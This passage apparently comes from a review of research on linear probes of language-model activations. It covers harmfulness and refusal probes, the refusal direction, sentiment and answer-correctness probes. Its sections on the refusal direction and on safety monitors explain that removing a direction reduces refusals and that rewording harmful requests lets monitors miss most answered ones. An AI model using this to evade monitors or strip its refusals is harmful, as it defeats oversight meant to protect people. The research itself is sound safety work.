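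Probes for narrower kinds of harm have transferred less well. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained one probe for each of 55 categories, such as employment scams and racial hate, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The data for each probe was 10 harmful prompts from its category and 10 Alpaca prompts. Mean accuracy was 0.89 for the residual stream and 0.90 for the outputs of the attention layers, but each probe was tested on only two held-out prompts, a tenth of its data.

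Shah and colleagues then combined the 55 probes into one detector that used their highest score, and tested it on HarmBench prompts and school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.60 for the residual stream and 0.65 for the attention outputs, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The residual-stream detector mostly erred by missing harmful prompts, even though taking the highest of 55 scores should make false alarms more likely.

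In all but one layer, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the combined size of the 55 attention-output probes' weight vectors. Shah and colleagues conclude that the many kinds of harm share a simple representation. But every probe used Alpaca for its harmless examples, so the probes may share a direction that separates Alpaca from the other dataset. Some of the highest-scoring words also fit this explanation, such as "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", which were among the top words for the weapons category at one layer.

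### Topic and style

Most of these experiments, like Zou and colleagues' harmfulness test, take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so any difference between the datasets can predict the label. All the AdvBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's sample end with a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca prompts end with punctuation, so a classifier that checks only the last character has an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before training, but differences in phrasing and subject are harder to remove.

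In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, which are classifiers similar in purpose to logistic regression, to detect harmful requests from the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These were at least 98% accurate on data similar to the training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of data, and usually above 95%.

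The activation probes did badly on new harmful prompts. After training on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, they correctly classified 0% to 31% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench prompts. They still correctly classified 79% to 95% of the new harmless prompts, so they classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

Differences in metric and training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's AUROCs of 0.96 or more. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, which gives a high AUROC, and still label every harmful prompt harmless at that threshold. They also trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions, so a probe could partly learn to tell questions from instructions. It would then misclassify AdvBench's harmful prompts, which are instructions. Llorente-Saguer's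 training data contained instructions in both classes.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed in much the same way. This is good evidence that the probes responded to the form of the request, although some of the altered prompts are odd enough that a model might process them unusually.

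When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that the original phrasing had caused the false alarms. But the probes had already labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts harmless, so they might have labelled these paraphrases harmless just because they were unfamiliar too. Running the probes on paraphrases of the harmful originals would have tested this.

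The probes also raised false alarms on the borderline prompts in XSTest, at rates of 40% to 80%. But when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether ordinary and harmful prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset. The models could therefore recognise harm in these benchmarks, so the failures came largely from what the probes had learned.

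### Predicting whether the model will refuse

Labeling data for a refusal probe takes more work, because researchers have to collect the model's responses and decide which are refusals. Few studies report accuracy on such labels. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) does, using 5,234 responses to jailbreak prompts, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. A language model judged 52% of them to be refusals. The linear probe used the last layer's activation at the token that ends the model's reasoning, and it was 89.19% accurate on the test set.

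Always predicting a refusal would get about 52%, so the chance-corrected score is about 0.78. Some of that score may still come from detecting harmful requests, because models answer most harmless requests and refuse many harmful ones. Comparing the refusal probe with a harmfulness probe on the same responses would show how much the refusal probe adds.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) avoids this confound by using only harmful prompts. Its logistic regression separates the 41 prompts the model refused from the 29 it answered with an AUROC of 0.85, plus or minus about 0.09. Activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision beyond the harmfulness of the request, though the sample is small. Researchers also use refusal probes as a step in other experiments. For example, *EmoRSS* (2026) uses one to choose a layer and a direction for studying unnecessary refusals.

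A refusal probe should at least beat the model's own output probabilities. "Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution" provides such a baseline for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On a balanced sample of labelled responses, the probability the model assigned to starting its response with "I can't" alone predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.764.

Errors in the labels also limit the score a probe can reach. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals in 50 hand-labelled responses. A safety classifier found 84% of them and labelled 86% of all responses correctly. A probe that classified every response correctly would score only 86% against labels of that quality.

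A model that samples its words at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so even a correct label can be unstable. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore collected eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. With only one response per request, some of the answered requests would have been counted as refused.

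### The refusal direction

The most cited work on refusal tests causation by changing a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions, and removing that direction reduced its refusals of harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

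This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the direction matters to the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how accurately the direction predicts refusals or what the direction represents. Llorente-Saguer built directions in the same way for four small chat models and used them to detect harmful prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.991. This result is unsurprising, because a chat model refuses most of the harmful prompts in these benchmarks and answers most of the harmless ones. The labels "harmful" and "refused" are therefore almost the same, much as the truth and the prescribed answer were in Jayabahu's conversations with allies.

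Later work also questions whether refusal depends on only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. A direction found with one set of harmful prompts may therefore predict other kinds of refusal poorly.

### Different tokens for harmfulness and refusal

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires cases where a model answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They took activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, which adds a few markers after the instruction to show that the user's turn is over.

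At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused, and separately for harmless ones that it answered. If μ₊ and μ₋ are these two averages, the score for a new activation h is

s = cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)

A positive score means that h is closer in direction to μ₊ than to μ₋. This is close to a difference-of-means probe, because when all the vectors have length 1, s is the projection of h onto μ₊ − μ₋.

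Zhao and colleagues compared scores at two tokens in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions had mostly positive scores even if the model answered them, and harmless ones had mostly negative scores even if it refused them. At the last token of the template, the scores instead followed the model's decision to answer or refuse, although in Llama 2 the signs of refusal appeared only in later layers.

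The study identified refusals by stock phrases, so it probably counted some refusals as answers. These errors probably did not cause the reversal, because the mislabelled refusals would still resemble other refusals at the last token of the template.

Zhao and colleagues then averaged the score at the instruction's last token over layers and used it as a harmfulness detector, called Latent Guard. The table shows its accuracy on harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused, along with the balanced accuracy of Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3.

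| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered | Balanced accuracy | Llama Guard 3, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 93.9% | 97% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 59.3% | 69% | 44% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 91.6% | 54.6% | 73% | 55% |

A perfect refusal detector would get all of these cases wrong, so the scores are good evidence that the probe tracks something closer to harmfulness. However, the scores for two of the models are well below the usual 98%. The two groups of prompts also come from different datasets, so differences in style may still contribute to the scores.

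A steering experiment supports the same distinction. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answers towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No", though that direction may partly promote words such as "No".

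Weng and colleagues' work suggests how training connects the two. They converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the scores of words associated with refusal and compliance. The change in the gap between these scores after each attention or perceptron update shows how much the update favours refusal. In all 18 pairs of models, the perceptron layers favoured refusing harmful prompts more in the chat model than in the base model. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the perceptrons' positive contributions in base models and 64% in chat models.

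In six models that reason before answering, harmfulness was detectable throughout the reasoning, but strong support for refusal appeared only at the start of the answer. A refusal probe may therefore fail on activations from the middle of the reasoning, even where a harmfulness probe works.

A harmfulness probe's direction can also change with the choice of position, even with the same labels. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer found an average angle of about 73° between directions from the last token of the template and directions from a pooled vector, which takes the highest value of each coordinate over all prompt tokens. Removing the last-token direction from the activations changed the AUROC of newly trained probes on pooled vectors by at most 0.02.

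These directions overlap, although Llorente-Saguer describes them as nearly orthogonal. The 73° angle between them corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3, while two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space would usually have a cosine of only about 0.03 in size. Each direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other kind of vector. The angle shows that there is no unique harmfulness direction for a probe to find, but not that one direction represents harm and the other refusal, since both came from the same harmful and harmless prompts.

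### Requests that the model answers

A safety monitor is most useful when the model would otherwise give a harmful answer. Karne measured how well monitors work in those cases, using 647 harmful requests and Gemma-4-31B-IT, a Google chat model. Karne varied the wording of each request but kept its aim the same, because wording affects whether the model refuses.

Following Zhao and colleagues' method, Karne measured harmfulness at the last token of each request, in standard deviations (SD) of the scores for ordinary harmless prompts. Depending on the wording, harmful requests that the model refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 SD above the harmless average, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 SD above it. With the threshold set at 2.1 SD for a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor caught most of the requests that the model refused but missed most of those it answered.

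The model refused 344 requests in one wording and answered them in another. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so the answered requests were not simply less harmful. The score therefore depended on the wording as well as on what the user was asking for.

This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can answer a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. The answered requests in Karne's data also score above the harmless average, but not by enough for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

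Overall recall, the share of harmful requests that a monitor catches, can hide this weakness. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor catches 95% of those but only 20% of the other 10. Its overall recall is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%

but it stops only 2 of the 10 requests that the model would have answered. Karne found the same kind of gap in all seven monitors in the main comparison, including a linear probe, an attention-based probe and four text classifiers. Most of them still had an AUROC above 0.85. Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests.

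Karne trained Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on harmful requests in several wordings. It then caught 98% of the held-out requests that the model answered in the hardest wording, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with similar wording. Adding harmless requests in the same range of wordings to the training data cut those false alarms to about 1%, and recall was still 89%. Karne did not retrain the linear probe in this way, so it is unclear whether doing so would help the probe as much.

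## Sentiment

Linear probes on recent Llama models classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with roughly 90% to 96% accuracy, so the often quoted figure of 90% is about right for sentiment. Zou and colleagues' work on emotion gives no accuracy for text, so it is not a source for this figure. A classifier that only counts words and phrases gets about 92% on long film reviews and 79% on short ones, so much of the probes' accuracy can be achieved without a language model.

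### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early result comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, which has no residual stream, on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, usually one character. The network read each review from left to right, updating a single state of 4,096 numbers, or units. They then trained a logistic regression on the state at the end of each review.

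The team trained the classifier with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, classifying by a threshold on this unit alone was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value also made the network write mostly positive or negative reviews, respectively.

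Radford and colleagues concluded that the sentiment neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by deleting the neuron and retraining the classifier. Accuracy changed by less than 0.7 percentage points on each of four review datasets. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment neuron. The information was therefore spread over many units, although it was convenient to read from this one.

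The classifier also gave too much weight to the end of the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, accuracy on the Treebank fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, about the same as calling every review favourable. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra words reduced accuracy to 50.3%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text was hardly affected.

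### A direction learned from adjectives

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in transformers. They made their training texts by putting about 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a film review template, which gave sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They took the activation at the adjective and found a direction with each of five methods.

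Three of the five methods were logistic regression, the difference of class means and PCA. The fourth, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without labels and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's. The fifth, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction to maximise the change in the model's next-word prediction when the activations' components along that direction are swapped between a positive and a negative review. It is not a probe in the usual sense. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

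Tigges and colleagues measured accuracy on individual tokens, not whole reviews. They projected tokens from ordinary web text onto each sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and had GPT-4 label the top and bottom 0.1% as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4's labels agreed with the projection from 78% of the time for the k-means direction to 89% for the logistic regression direction. These figures exclude the tokens in between, which GPT-4 mostly labelled neutral.

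Another of their tests is closer to an ordinary transfer test. The k-means direction, found from adjectives, separated new adjectives and verbs perfectly in most layers of GPT-2 small. On adverbs describing how a traveller walked, it was 50% accurate at layer 0, 84% at layer 6 and 32% at the last layer. The word lists are short, but the direction clearly generalized best to new kinds of words in the middle layers.

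### Swapping and removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction. They took phrases from the Treebank that Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, already classified perfectly, which excluded 17% of the examples. They matched these into 460 pairs of positive and negative phrases with the same number of tokens. If h and h′ are the activations for the two phrases and v is a direction of length 1, the altered activation is

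h̃ = h + [(h′ − h)·v] v

This replaces only the component along v. The table shows how often the swap reversed the model's answer and how much it changed the gap between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". Each figure comes from the best layer.

| Direction | Answers reversed, templated reviews | Answers reversed, Treebank | Average shift, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
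| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 53.5% therefore comes from a direction trained to change the model's output. Logistic regression does much worse on this measure, partly because an answer reverses only if the gap crosses zero. If a shift of 100% takes the gap to its value for the other phrase, a typical pair needs about 50% to reverse. Logistic regression shifts the gap by 31%, which is a real effect but usually too small to change the answer.

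Removing the sentiment direction had a larger effect. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Pythia-2.8b, using Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. They used distributed alignment search to find the direction. Removing it at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

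### Commas, names and negation

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at the commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. Replacing each comma's whole activation with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, so most of the information the model used from the commas for this task was probably about sentiment.

The model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at a token with no sentiment of its own, then reads it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation. They traced it in short stories. In one example, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both get an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads read from the comma after "John hates parties" and write to the later mention of "John" and to the word "feels". Other heads then use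 those two positions to predict the answer.

With attention patterns held fixed, swapping information between stories with opposite preferences reduced the gap between the scores for the two answers by 37% when done only at the commas, and by 38% when done at the phrases before them. Punctuation also mattered more over longer distances. In versions where each preference ended in a full stop, the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it. This rose to 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens were added after each preference. A probe can therefore find a sentence's sentiment at its final punctuation mark, even though the mark itself is neutral.

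Negation shows that the direction reflects context as well as individual words. In a set of 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it", Tigges and colleagues compared the projection at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. The projection changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method, and logistic regression reached 100%. Early layers mostly reflect the tone of "doubt" itself, while later layers take "don't" into account, which is possible at "doubt" only because "don't" comes first. Similarly, truth probes on city sentences failed on "not" in early layers but recovered in the middle ones.

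### Variation beyond the shared direction

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of further structure in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a change to a restaurant booking, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted each negative text's activation from its positive counterpart's and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

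On new events, this direction closely matched the average difference for each group of tones or audiences, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. But removing it from the individual differences left 83% to 91% of their length.

These results are compatible because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each pair. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 2 at right angles to it. Removing the shared part leaves

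2/√(1² + 2²) ≈ 89%

of the length. Averaging 33 such differences, the number of events in the test set, shrinks the unrelated part to about 2/√33 ≈ 0.35, so the average has a cosine of about 0.94 with the shared direction.

In the real data, the remainder still identified the tone and the intended audience better than it did with shuffled labels, so it was not all noise. In Llama, adding a tone's component while the model wrote moved the text towards that tone in 92.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and 98.7% of the texts stayed positive or negative as requested. The representation of a favourable remark therefore depends on its tone and intended audience. Some of the remainder must also come from differences in the events and wording.

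A probe can be accurate despite a large remainder, because accuracy only requires positive and negative texts to have clearly different projections onto the probe's direction, however much they vary in other directions.

### Accuracy on whole reviews

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, measured accuracy on whole texts. They trained 12 kinds of classifier on the residual streams of three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each text they used either the last token or a pooled vector, such as the average over all tokens. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Treebank, Rotten Tomatoes consists of short film reviews, and Emotion has six classes, including joy, anger and fear. These are the accuracies for the 8B model:

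| Dataset | Linear probe, last token | Best probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.3% | 96.1% (linear) | 93.4% |
| IMDB | 92.7% | 95.8% (non-linear) | 94.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 91.8% | 92.0% (non-linear) | 90.2% |
| Emotion | 68.9% | 86.9% (linear) | 44.6% |

On the three review datasets, probing the 8B model is little more accurate than asking it directly, and on IMDB the linear probe at the last token is slightly less accurate. Probing has a much larger advantage with the 1B model, which classifies only 69% to 72% of the reviews correctly when asked, while the best probes on it reach 89% to 95%.

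Di Palma and colleagues describe only training and test sets, so they probably chose the best layer, classifier and pooling method by test accuracy. With test sets of 1,066 to 7,000 reviews, this is unlikely to have raised the reported accuracy by more than one or two percentage points. They did not test how well a probe trained on film reviews works on other subjects, such as finance or health care.

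### What word counts achieve

Sentiment is an easy property to probe because reviewers usually state their verdict in words such as "superb" and "boring". The words in "Paris is in Australia" do not show that the sentence is false to anyone who doesn't know where Paris is. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, can therefore do well on reviews. It scores a text by

s = Σ n(x)·r(x) + b

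where n(x) is the number of times word x appears and r(x) is its weight. In naive Bayes, the weight is the logarithm of how much more common the word is in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones.

A linear probe on averaged activations can come close to doing the same thing. If T is the number of tokens and hₜ the activation at token t, its score is

w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_T)/T + b

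Before the first layer, hₜ depends almost entirely on which word is at position t, so the probe adds up one fixed weight per word. This may explain why the 8B model's best emotion probe, which combined the mean, maximum and minimum over tokens, used layer 0. The result may largely reflect which words the texts contain, though Di Palma and colleagues take it to mean that emotions are easiest to detect in early layers.

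In *Baselines and Bigrams* (2012), Wang and Manning introduced NBSVM, a stronger word-count baseline that uses naive Bayes weights in a linear classifier and counts short phrases as well as single words. They note on their project page that at least two other papers from 2012 reported results on the same datasets that were no better than those of a linear classifier with word pairs. The single-word scores below come from *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis*, an independent attempt to reproduce their results, and the phrase scores come from Radford and colleagues.

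| Classifier | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, naive Bayes | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| Words and short phrases, NBSVM | 91.9% | 79.4% |
| Recurrent network, all 4,096 units | 92.9% | 86.9% |
| Llama 8B, linear probe, last token | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3B, linear probe, pooled tokens | 95.2% | 90.9% |

The last-token probe beats phrase counts by less than a point on IMDB, but by 12 points on Rotten Tomatoes. If Garg's correction uses the phrase counts as the floor, its scores are

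(92.7 − 91.9)/(100 − 91.9) ≈ 0.1

on IMDB and

(91.8 − 79.4)/(100 − 79.4) ≈ 0.6

on Rotten Tomatoes. The IMDB comparison is rough, because Di Palma and colleagues used a smaller sample with a limit on length, and word counts might do worse on it.

Length probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets. If each evaluative word indicates the correct sentiment 70% of the time, a text with one such word gives 70% accuracy, while a majority vote over 11 independent words gives about 92%. Words in real reviews are not independent, because reviews repeat themselves, but a long review still has many more words that can outweigh a misleading phrase. Long reviews are therefore easier for any method, including contrast-consistent search, and short ones are a better test of whether a probe detects more than vocabulary.

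Some short reviews contain no evaluative words. For example, Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers mislabeled a review that describes a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others in a blender.

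## Whether the model will answer correctly

The best-studied meta-cognitive property is whether a model will answer a question correctly. Linear probes usually predict this with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.85 when the test questions resemble the ones the probe was trained on. Most of that score seems to come from information about the question, because a probe on a different model's activations predicts the first model's correctness almost as well.

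Researchers get the labels by asking the model each question and marking its answers right or wrong. They can then record the activation at three points. At the last token of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe has to predict whether the answer will be correct. Midway through written-out reasoning, the activation can also carry information about how the reasoning is going. After the answer, the claim is complete, so the task is much like classifying statements as true or false.

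### Forecasts on factual questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly, using six models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 60,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA to train a difference-of-means probe that separates questions the model goes on to answer correctly from those it gets wrong. They set aside 10,000 of the questions for choosing the layer, so that this choice did not inflate the scores. They then tested the same probe direction on five other datasets.

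As text baselines, they trained two classifiers on embeddings of the questions from an OpenAI model. One was a logistic regression, and the other used boosted decision trees, which can combine features in non-linear ways. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
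|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the boosted trees beat the probe for all six models without using any activations. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, since a difference of means is a cruder method than either text classifier. Still, a score of 0.78 on familiar questions is not evidence that a model's activations contain information about its own abilities beyond what is in the question's text.

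The transfer results favour the probe much more. The text classifiers probably learned which trivia topics each model gets wrong, which helped little on cities and not at all on sums. The probe's direction kept working on both. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a real signal of competence. That is plausible, but they compared the probe only with text embeddings, so another language model's activations might have transferred equally well. Asking the model how confident it is also sometimes works better than probing it. For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence reached 0.913 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

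Even when a probe ranked new questions well, the threshold set on trivia did not work for them. On the city questions, the probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84 but an accuracy of 50.0%. This seems to be balanced accuracy, because the model got 73% of the cities right, so putting every question in one class would otherwise score 73% or 27%. Even on TriviaQA, the probes' accuracies were only 67% to 75%.

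Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as wrong. Those questions had the lowest scores, so part of the probe's AUROC comes from predicting when the model will decline to answer. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those with the highest scores included Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as confidence, but it may also reflect how familiar the subject of the question is.

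### Known and forgotten facts

Ferrando and colleagues found features that separate familiar people, films and places, which a model can recall facts about, from unfamiliar ones. Steering a chat model with these features made it refuse or invent answers. But a model can recall one fact about a film and not another. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B had such partial recall for 1,865 out of 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs. They therefore labelled individual facts, such as who directed a particular film, and trained a probe on the last token before the answer.

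Their labels come from the model's output probabilities rather than from its answers. A fact counts as known if more of the correct answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. These are the results on held-out facts:

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.0% | 50.9% | 0.896 |
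| Gemma 2 9B | 82.9% | 56.4% | 0.903 |
| Pythia 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.1% | 80.3% | 0.842 |
| Pythia 12B | 79.4% | 67.4% | 0.846 |

The accuracies are nearly identical, but after correction for the baseline, the scores are 0.63 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.14 for Pythia 1.4B and 0 for Pythia 70M.

The AUROCs of about 0.9 for the Gemma models are higher than those for forecasts on trivia, probably because the task is easier. A token ranked 500th is very unlikely to be the model's answer, so the model may get many of the "known" facts wrong. The data also mostly excludes facts whose tokens have middling probability, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. The type of fact could also reveal the label. If a film's language is nearly always among the likely tokens and its director often isn't, a probe can score well by detecting which of the two the prompt asks for.

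### Forecasts in mathematics

The trivia direction was close to useless on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts separately from success at reasoning. The prompts may also have contributed, because Qwen 2.5 7B probably had to answer without writing out its working. It solved only 36% of the problems in their test, while the 1.5B version solved 69% in another study. Directions found on GSM8K itself were 65% to 67% accurate, so the activations did contain some information about whether the model would answer correctly.

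Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained logistic regression probes directly on mathematics problems. They chose the layer and the token on validation data and used each test set once. Their text baselines were the length of the problem and a classifier on word counts that gives rare words more weight. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and AIME is a much harder competition for strong secondary-school students. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the most common of five answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B is right:

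| Problems | Test size | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.784 | 0.568 | 0.59 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.765 | 0.840 | 0.72 |

The probe clearly leads on the first two datasets and transfers between them. It scores 0.794 on MATH when trained on GSM8K, and 0.720 on GSM8K when trained on MATH. On MATH, scores for a single answer to each problem are similar to those for a vote, at 0.827 for the probe and 0.760 for word counts.

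On AIME, word counts do better than the probe, but the model got only 3 of the 30 problems right, so the AUROC is based on just 3 × 27 = 81 pairs of problems. The probe ranks 62 of these pairs correctly, and word counts rank 68 correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report a score of 0.679 for what appears to be the same probe. The AIME results can't settle which method is better.

The same problem affects one of their main conclusions, that forecasts get worse when a model reasons for longer. They tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, and the probe's average AUROC over the three datasets fell from 0.78 with low reasoning effort to 0.70 with medium and 0.64 with high. But with high effort the model got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right, so the AIME AUROC of 0.375 depends on two mistakes. On MATH, the AUROC hardly changed (0.848 with low effort, 0.855 with high). The best evidence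 for a decline comes from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), where the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on nearly 3,000 problems.

The AMC data also includes difficulty ratings estimated from students' results, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could check whether the probe only detects how hard a problem is for people. They trained one set of probes to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model succeeds. They scored both sets with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate, although noise in the estimated success rates also lowers the second figure.

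A problem's difficulty for students is easier to decode from a model's activations than the model's own chance of success. But probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results still predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did. So these probes detect more than how hard a problem is for humans, though they could be detecting how hard it is for language models in general.

The forecasts are accurate enough to help choose which of several models should attempt a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them this way on MATH and got about the same accuracy as always using the strongest model, 92%, at roughly 70% lower cost. This use doesn't depend on whether the probe detects a representation of the model's own abilities or just the difficulty of the problem.

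### During the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it, and try again before giving a final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could predict if these intermediate answers were correct. They split each chain of reasoning into sections at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to extract the answer from each section and check whether it was correct. The probe uses the last layer's activation at the end of the section.

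Their probe is sometimes a small neural network. They tried a linear version and versions with 16 or 32 hidden units, then kept the smallest of the ten that did best on validation data. They kept the linear version for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The table covers five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which their developers had trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic problems.

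| Dataset | Probe accuracy | Correct answers in the training data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76–91% | 64–84% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MATH | 80–89% | 68–84% | 0.03–0.07 |
| AIME | 75–91% | 26–55% | 0.09–0.14 |
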